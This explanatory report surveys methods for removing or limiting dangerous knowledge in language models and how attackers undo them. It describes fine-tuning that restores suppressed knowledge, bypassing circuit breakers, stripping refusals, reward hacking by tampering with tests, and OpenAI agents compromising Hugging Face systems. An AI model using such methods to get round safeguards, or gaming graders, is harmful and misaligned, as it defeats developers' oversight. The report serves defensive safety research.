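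### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a few parts of every layer for the target domain. They designed it so that the rest of the network learns to work without those parts. In their Wikipedia model, the reserved parts of each layer were 1 of 32 attention heads (which combine information from different tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons.

When the model trains on text labelled as target domain, it predicts with all its weights, but the software discards the gradients for the ordinary weights, so only the reserved weights change. When the text is clearly about something else, the software temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model predicts with only the ordinary weights. Text without a confident label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

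Cloud and colleagues masked the signals between layers. According to Shilov and colleagues, this distorts the gradients of other weights and still lets target-domain text change some ordinary weights. Calculating all the gradients normally and then discarding some of them is less disruptive and confines target-domain knowledge more strictly.

To find out how much unlabelled text gets past the method, Shilov and colleagues hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories in their bilingual experiment. In one run, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

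leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, mislabelled text would be a smaller problem in large models, but a model with 64 million weights is very small to extrapolate from.

To look for direct evidence of absorption, Shilov and colleagues switched off the masks. Spanish text then mostly changed the reserved weights, and English text mostly changed the ordinary ones. However, the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish ended up in them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too. Spanish is probably an easy subject to confine, since it shares few words with English.

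Biology overlaps more with neighbouring subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers gave each article one topic label from Wikipedia's own classifier, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on the neighbouring subjects was between theirs, because it trained on medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter removed but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. The compute penalty on general knowledge was about 5%.

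Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal parts of biology and other text until it matched the unlimited model's loss on biology. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, needed only 13 million.

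The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Undoing the masking therefore took two-thirds as much biology text as the developer had started with, which is not far from teaching the subject from scratch. Some of the resistance may be due to the masked model being slightly weaker overall. In the later part of fine-tuning, it recovered at the same pace as a weakly filtered model of equal general ability.

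Masking is therefore no harder to undo than a strict filter, but it does less harm to the model's abilities in neighbouring subjects and is less affected by labelling errors.

### Modules that a developer can switch on

Selective Gradient Masking produces two versions of a model, one with the target domain and one without, but a developer might want more than two. The *Gradient Routing* researchers proposed a "principle of least capability" in a blog post, under which each user or application gets only the risky capabilities it needs. For example, a biosecurity laboratory might get virology but not hacking. With filtering, each combination of capabilities requires another pretraining run.

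Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get all the combinations from one run. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each dual-use subject. Each is a tenth as wide as the core it sits beside. The layer's output is

output = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(input)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules and mᵢ is a switch, either 0 or 1. The core's switch is always 1.

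When the model trains on virology text, it uses the core and the virology module. The module learns from every batch of this text, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). Letting the core learn from more batches improves the model's virology but makes the knowledge harder to remove. When the model trains on general text, the core learns and the software occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core works equally well with or without one. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on.

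Roland and colleagues score models by the inverse of compute slowdown, so 1 means as good as the unlimited model and 0.5 means a slowdown of 2. In a test with children's stories sorted by topic, a small model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens when the matching module was on. It scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered text.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A single GRAM run closely matched five separate runs on filtered data, one that excluded all four subjects and four that each included only one of them. Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, which suggests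 that four modules could give 2⁴ = 16 usable versions of the model.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, GRAM scored 0.60 on subjects it was supposed to lack and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. These scores correspond to slowdowns of about 1.7 and 1.2 times, far below the slowdowns in the thousands that Rathi and Radford reported for medicine. Each dual-use subject was only about 0.25% of the training text, so the unlimited model probably had less specialist knowledge to lose.

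The gap between limited and unlimited models widened as Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion, GRAM's score on the virology it was supposed to keep didn't fit the trend. They attribute this to the settings and mark their guess at the correct value on the graph. The trend is encouraging, but the evidence is weakest at the largest sizes, which matter most.

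A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. The developer trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called an adapter for each subject. Adapters fell behind GRAM only when the researchers switched on several at once or removed half the labels. Roland and colleagues think their setup favoured adapters because it had so little dual-use text. Still, a developer who has good labels and needs one subject at a time may have little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated.

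It is less clear how well this limit would survive an open release than it is for Selective Gradient Masking. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, which they describe as the budget of a limited adversary. They expect more data to restore some of the capability. A developer would delete the modules from an openly released copy but keep them in a hosted one for its access tiers, so anyone who stole the hosted weights would get the modules too.

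Roland and colleagues say that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could either reinforce or erode the separation, and nobody yet knows which. They report only losses on text, not performance on practical tasks such as breaking into computers. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Models that re-derive missing knowledge

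With GRAM, as with data filtering, a model could still learn the missing subject from supplied documents or work it out from what it still knows. An unsigned note on the LessWrong page where Roland and colleagues summarise their work argues that both methods would remain useful. Its writer considers a user who feeds a model a huge amount of virology and gets it to derive dangerous instructions. The developer of a closed model could monitor that material and step in before the model answers. The writer adds that making the model derive the knowledge is no worse than supplying it from the start, and that the user needs more compute because the model has to read millions of tokens first.

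As with filtering, the point about monitoring applies only to hosted models. A model may also need to read less than the note assumes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed only an abstract to answer a question about a paper, although finding a fact in an abstract is far easier than deriving a procedure.

The note sets aside models that could reconstruct virology from general biology and chemistry. Monitoring the user's documents wouldn't help with such models, because the user needn't provide anything suspicious. The developer would have to detect the answer in the model's output. The note also leaves open what happens with models that keep learning after release, which could gradually relearn a subject in their ordinary weights. None of the experiments with masks or modules tested either possibility.

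### Training against the target domain

Masks and modules are meant to produce, at best, a model as ignorant as one that never read the target text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether pretraining could make a model harder to teach than a merely ignorant one. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the target domain and biology as the closest subject the model should retain.

They began with a filter. A classifier ranked documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranking ones until 20% of all tokens were gone. This caught 99% of the medical documents, at the price that more than half of the removed documents weren't medical. They then used the most clearly medical part of the removed text, equal to 5% of the original tokens, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on this text, which moves the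 weights in the direction that *raises* the loss. Leaving out the refinements of real training software, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × gradient

suppression step: new weights = old weights + cη × gradient

where η is the step size and c the strength of the suppression. They set c to 5 in the main runs and to 3 for the largest model. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute.

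Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At the largest size, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, and the one trained with filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the three smaller sizes, in increasing order, the ratios were 3, 4 and 14. At the largest size, RMU on top of filtering required only 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and token filtering required 2.2 times as many.

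Suppression mostly hurt performance on medicine. On the correct answers to medical questions, the largest suppressed model's loss was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 higher for filtering alone. On biology questions, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44, and the loss on general text barely changed.

The timing of the suppression matters a lot. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same kind of medical documents after pretraining, the model with 521 million weights took only 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. Spreading the ascent through pretraining raised this to 13.5 times. They don't know why, but one of their suggestions is that the suppression steps weaken medical predictions while the ordinary steps in between keep rebuilding useful ones.

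The training software normally keeps a running record of past gradients to smooth out its steps. When ordinary and suppression steps shared this record, the finished model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance in biology. Glarou and Jaggi therefore kept a separate record for each type of step.

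### Relative gains and absolute costs

Twenty times as much fine-tuning sounds like a strong defence, but it is 20 times a very small number. The largest model read about 20 tokens per weight in pretraining, or 20.6 billion in all, so

2.09 million ÷ 20,600 million ≈ 0.01%

At about 41,000 tokens per step, an attacker would need roughly 51 steps against the suppressed model and 2 or 3 against the filtered one. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the 51 steps take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about half a minute on one chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Finding good settings would take longer but still require little compute. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small in absolute terms.

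These figures seem to contradict other results for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of biology text, but a filtered model here resisted only 100,000.

| Study and limit | Weights in the model | What counted as recovery | Target-domain tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Unfiltered model's score on biological-threat questions | Not reached after 300 million | 0.05% |
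| Shilov and colleagues, masking | 254 million | Unlimited model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

The studies differ in model size and subject, but their definitions of recovery probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, and they tested it on research papers. A filtered model can catch up partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their attacker had no such shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues tested with questions, where knowing how papers are written helps less.

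Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this reading. In the filtered model with 521 million weights, the fine-tuning that restored its predictions of PubMed papers did not improve its answers to medical questions. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards. These figures come from slightly different checkpoints, but the direction is the same in both of their comparisons. The suppressed model was even further behind on the questions when its predictions of PubMed papers had recovered to the same point. So 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is enough to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, but matching its knowledge of medicine would take more, and Glarou and Jaggi don't say how much more.

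Comparing ratios within a study is therefore safer than comparing token counts between studies, but a ratio from one study can't simply be applied to another. Nobody has tested whether filtering with suppression could withstand 6 billion tokens, the figure obtained by multiplying O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million by 20. Glarou and Jaggi tested neither a hazardous subject nor a model the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

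The value of a factor of 20 also depends on how much target-domain text exists. If a research paper is about 7,000 tokens long, 0.10 million tokens is around 15 papers and 2.09 million is around 300. In medicine, either number of papers is easy to download. In a narrow field where most of the useful knowledge is secret or was never written down, 300 papers could be much harder to find than 15.

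## Removing knowledge from a finished model by fine-tuning

Filters, masks and suppression steps have to be in place during pretraining. A developer with a finished model can fine-tune it instead, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

Developers use three kinds of fine-tuning to limit a finished model's capabilities. Refusal training changes the model's disposition by teaching it to decline certain requests. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge of the target domain from the weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to stop other people from restoring or adding a capability through later fine-tuning.

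### Teaching a model to refuse

One common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For a dangerous request, the preferred reply is a refusal. The loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(refusal)/p₀(refusal)) − log(p(answer)/p₀(answer))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the answer less likely. For harmless requests the developer swaps the roles, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model still knows the answer.

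In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, this way to compare it with models that had undergone unlearning. GPT-4 wrote questions from the scientific papers that accompany the WMDP test, and the preferred reply to each dangerous question was one of 80 stock refusals. Half of the training examples were dangerous questions, and the rest were harmless questions and ordinary conversation.

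The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, close to chance. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal alone couldn't lower the score. Even so, a model that has only learned to refuse can score as low on this test as one that has lost the knowledge. The training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, from 58.1% to 49.7%.

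### Unlearning with RMU

The best-known unlearning method for dangerous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers build on. RMU scrambles the activations at one fairly early layer when the text belongs to the target domain, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. Its loss has two parts:

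loss = ‖h(x_target) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_other) − h₀(x_other)‖²

Here h(x) denotes the activations that text x produces in the model being trained, and h₀(x) denotes those it produces in the original model. The vector u has a random direction fixed throughout training, c is a large number, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part pulls activations on target-domain text towards the meaningless vector c·u. The second part keeps activations on other text near their original values.

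On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell by only one point. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU by two points. The Zephyr model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the MMLU average doesn't show. The second part of the loss function did little to protect these neighbouring subjects, because its text came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but the method worked better without them, because training on text so close to the target domain tended to teach the model that domain again.

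The Center for AI Safety, in its web summary *The WMDP Benchmark*, claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas earlier safeguards only teach a model to suppress it. The claim concerned an earlier version of the method, and some evidence supported it. Prompts designed to get past refusals failed, and simple classifiers trained to read the answers from RMU models' activations did only slightly better than chance. But these tests assumed an attacker who could send prompts but not change the weights.

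### Circuit breaking

RMU needs someone to find a good value for c by trial and error. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the random vector and asked only that the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones:

loss = a·max(0, cos(h(x_harmful), h₀(x_harmful))) + b·‖h(x_other) − h₀(x_other)‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the first part has no further effect. Training starts with b at zero and ends with a and b equal, so the emphasis shifts from disruption toward preserving everything else. The examples are mainly harmful replies rather than texts about a subject. If a circuit-broken model begins such a reply, its activations no longer support the rest, and the output tends to become incoherent.

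Zou and colleagues tested a refusal-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without circuit breaking, on harmful requests in ten conditions, nine of which used a technique for getting past safeguards. Circuit breaking cut the average compliance rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's score on a test of conversation almost didn't change.

That result was impressive in June 2024, but it looked much weaker within weeks. Schwinn made a few simple changes to one of the tests and got past the safeguard every time (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). His test required direct access to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which Zou and colleagues consider an unrealistically strong assumption. It is unrealistic for a hosted model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has that access.

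### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

If a model regains dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues ran this test with biology texts from WMDP's harmless collection. They compared refusal training, RMU and NPO, which trains a model away from given answers without teaching it to refuse instead. Before any of these treatments, the model scored 64.4%.

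| Limit | Biology score with the limit | After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | Share of the lost points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts can't teach a model virology, so any virology knowledge it regains must already have been in the model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered completely. RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, even though only RMU was meant to erase the knowledge. In another test, Łucki and colleagues altered the RMU model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. Its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's.

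RMU did hide the knowledge better from inspection. When the researchers tried to read answers directly from the middle layers, they got about half right in the refusal-trained model but only 31.8% in the RMU model. Relying on inspection would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

These experiments date from 2024 and all use one fairly small model, but O'Brien and colleagues' later tests of circuit breaking and Shilov and colleagues' later tests of RMU support the same conclusion.

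How much knowledge comes back also depends on how well someone fine-tunes. In the 2026 conference paper *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned limited versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the target domain. The RMU model's biology score rose to 48.4% and the refusal-trained model's to 54.5%. Łucki and colleagues had restored more of the RMU model's knowledge with ten unrelated examples. The most likely explanation is a difference in training settings, so a low score after fine-tuning can reflect a weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

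### Why the changes are shallow

Fine-tuning changes a model only as much as is needed to lower the loss. With refusal training or RMU, the network only has to recognise the subject and respond differently. Removing the knowledge would be much harder, because the same weights also serve neighbouring subjects, and damaging those raises the part of the loss meant to preserve them. Fine-tuning therefore usually makes a small change to the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Łucki and colleagues found that 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model and 2.4% in the refusal-trained model accounted for a good part of the effect. Disabling those weights raised each model's biology score by at least 10 points.

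A better loss might seem to be the answer. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested that hope by giving an unlearning method the best target it could have. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the target domain. They also trained an "oracle" on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. The loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

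loss = Σ p_T(w)·log(p_T(w)/p_S(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, p_T is the probability that the teacher (here the oracle) gives to w, and p_S is the student's. It is zero when the two agree completely.

The two models now made almost the same predictions. Yet when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. So a model that behaves exactly like one that never learned a capability may still have that capability in suppressed form, and no test of its outputs alone would reveal this.

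### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a third model from random weights to match the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The training had given it the behaviour the researchers wanted, and its weights contained no old knowledge to recover.

An oracle is not a practical teacher, because a developer who had one could release it instead. Lee and colleagues therefore used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. One of their methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads target-domain text. A student that copies this teacher learns to make the same uninformative guesses about Korean but learns English normally. The students took much longer to relearn the target domain than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as long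 as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

The quality of the teacher matters. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, while the MaxEnt teacher had 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights takes a great deal of compute. To save some of it, the researchers tried damaging the unlearned model partway and then repairing it by distillation:

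damaged weights = (1 − α)·unlearned weights + αβ·noise

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

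UNDO saves compute only compared with training the model a second time. If the original run took 100 units of compute, UNDO would bring the total to between 160 and 180, and retraining would bring it to 200. A developer who had filtered the data at the outset would have used about 100. Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already planned to do it. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first adds little compute.

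Results on dangerous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, and distilled it on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original pretraining data. This consistently slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar tradeoff between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the shortage of distillation text. They may be right, but the strongest results still come from very small models and from subjects such as Korean, which made up half of the training text.

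### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide some of this durability without rebuilding the network. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a January 2025 review, concluded that the existing methods caused major losses in efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. A more recent method, by Tian and Zhou, finds the attention heads most involved in harmful content and disturbs them during unlearning, so that the result doesn't depend on one fragile direction in the activations. They report that it withstood fine-tuning better than RMU and refusal training, in a comparison that plots results for up to 50 fine-tuning examples.

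Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the learning signal itself. They begin with what happens in a single small step of someone else's fine-tuning. To a first approximation,

gain in target-domain score ≤ η × L × ‖g‖

where η is the step size, L limits how sharply the score can respond to changes in the weights, and g is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the target domain. The model's score at release doesn't appear in the formula. Ordinary unlearning lowers that score and may leave g as large as before.

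Their method makes g smaller by using a feature of many current models. Each layer contains thousands of gates. The gate's input is a number u, and its output is φ(u), where φ is a fixed curve that flattens out when u is very negative. During training, the gradient for the gate's weights contains the slope of that curve as a factor:

gradient = k × φ′(u) × input to the layer

where k collects the influence of the rest of the network. With the curve that Llama and Qwen models use, the slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. A gate that sits far down the flat part hardly learns.

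The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of target-domain text and notes which gates' inputs rise, since these are the gates that learning recruits. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains with the loss

loss = suppression + λ₁·mean of max(0, u − τ)² + λ₂·retention

The middle term, the seal, averages over the chosen gates and pushes their inputs below a negative threshold τ. The other two terms suppress answers in the target domain and preserve ordinary ones, much as in earlier unlearning methods.

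Li and colleagues tested the idea on Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning the limited models on WMDP documents that the defence had not used. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the biology questions and 30.2% on the cybersecurity ones, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for the unprotected model. The best older methods scored 34.8% and 31.1%, so most of the protection came from suppression that other methods also provide.

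The best older method on biology was RMU, which withstood 125 updates of 16 examples each, or 2,000 examples from the target domain. Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's effect on the same base model with ten examples. The two teams' RMU models may differ, but the simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used a very small step size, was a weak attack. If so, it shows little about how well the seal would withstand a strong one.

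A second set of tests used facts about invented authors, which the models had never seen. The sealed models usually resisted learning these facts slightly better than models with other defences. But on the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion weights, sealing gave no protection when the attacker's facts differed from the developer's sample. After five passes through the data, the sealed model scored 92.9% on a measure of how much of the answers it could reproduce, compared with 90.9% for a model with no defence. The score was 45.1% when the developer had trained on the same facts the attacker later used, but real developers can't count on knowing those facts in advance.

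Gradient sealing also only partly closed the chosen gates. In a 2-billion-weight model, their average slope fell by about 24% on target-domain text and 11% on retained text. The method is new, and later versions may close the gates further, provided that the retained capabilities don't depend on the same gates.

### Fine-tuning a model towards misuse before release

A developer can run the attack on its own model before publishing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b. They criticised the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because the refusal rate covers only the released version and attackers can change the model.

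The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

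For biology, they also trained the model with a web browser and a collection of specialist questions. One test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

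In hacking, by contrast, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, after the researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges in which the solver has to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

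The contrast fits the difference between suppressed and missing capabilities. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the end of refusals and to the use of a browser. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no suppressed ability to uncover, and browsing rarely helped. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon. It had already been trained extensively in such general skills, and training on a few hundred more challenges didn't fix these weaknesses.

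According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

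Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that this pretraining might have brought out more capability. Although the study was well funded, its result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. It also reflects only the methods used at the time, and attackers can apply better data and scaffolding to a downloaded model for years.

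The researchers point out that the comparison with rivals has its own weakness. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a significant step. They want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### Fine-tuning services and released weights

Relearning also threatens closed models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out.

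A developer keeps more control by offering fine-tuning as a service than by releasing the weights. It can inspect the training data, choose the training method, cap the number of steps, test the new model before the customer uses it, and keep filters on its answers. Someone with the weights can try different fine-tuning settings until one works, without anyone else knowing.

Inspecting the fine-tuning data is a weaker check than it seems. If ten harmless biology texts can restore most of what RMU suppressed, a reviewer looking for dangerous material will find nothing to object to, and the customer may not have intended any harm. Capping the amount of training wouldn't help either, since any cap loose enough for a useful service would allow ten examples. The developer has to test each customer's fine-tuned model, with a serious attempt to elicit the suppressed knowledge.

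## Choosing the skills a model practises in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives models much of their practice at long tasks, including programming work that resembles hacking. Since hacking depends heavily on practised skill, a developer might hope to limit a model's hacking ability by controlling what it practises.

### How practice changes the weights

In a reinforcement learning environment for programming, the model might get a faulty program and a computer to work on, and an automatic grader checks whether the repaired version passes a set of tests. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness, and receives a reward for each attempt. In a simple version of the method, each attempt changes the weights by

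change = η × (r − r̄) × gradient of log p

where η is the step size, r the reward for this attempt, r̄ the average reward over all attempts at the task, and p the probability that the model gave to the actions it took. Attempts that scored above average become more likely, and those that scored below average become less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.2 gives each success a value of +0.8 and each failure −0.2. If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Practice therefore improves skills the model already shows occasionally, so developers need tasks at the right level of difficulty.

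Updates that train one skill also affect others, because many skills use the same weights. An update that makes a model better at repairing programs may also make it better at breaking into them.

### What a developer can choose

A developer first chooses the environments in which a model practises. Moonshot, for instance, removed cyber-related material from both its training text and its reinforcement learning environments. If a model could learn a skill only through practice, leaving out the relevant environments would prevent it from learning that skill.

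Stopping reinforcement learning early leaves the model less skilled at everything it was practising, much like a cap on pretraining compute. A developer can instead shorten practice on one group of tasks, but the model may keep improving at those tasks by practising similar ones.

A developer's third choice is what to reward. The developer can keep an environment but penalise certain actions in it, such as attempts to break out of the computer set aside for the task. Like refusal training, the penalty suppresses a capability. It makes these attempts less likely, but the weights may still hold the ability to make them.

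A badly designed grader can accidentally teach a model to hack, even in an environment meant to teach ordinary programming. If tampering with the tests is the easiest way to get a high score, attempts that do so will earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this problem, known as reward hacking, as more serious when models can carry out cyberattacks. The company now trains its most capable models to be less likely to exploit weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools and oversight. A developer who wants to keep hacking out of training therefore has to remove the hacking environments and also check the programming ones for this flaw.

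Finally, the developer decides how much internet access the model has during training. OpenAI tightened this access after its agents compromised systems in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now isolates its riskier training work from the internet, with controls designed so that breaking through one is not enough to get out. Isolation protects other people's computers during training but does little to limit the model's hacking skill, because a model can practise hacking just as well on an isolated machine.

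### Whether hacking skill stays low without hacking tasks

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, the model can find previously unknown software flaws with little human help and, in many cases, turn them into working exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner did not allow.

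Anthropic says it did not set out to teach the model to exploit software flaws. Its security researchers called these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", in a post quoted by the blogger harshitrathod (2026). They wrote that the same improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This is plausible, since both jobs involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it goes wrong, running it and revising the guess.

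Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a test that gives a model a known flaw in real software and asks for an exploit that retrieves a secret. With two hours per task and some of the software's usual defences switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models. The institute added that performance in this field was already improving rapidly.

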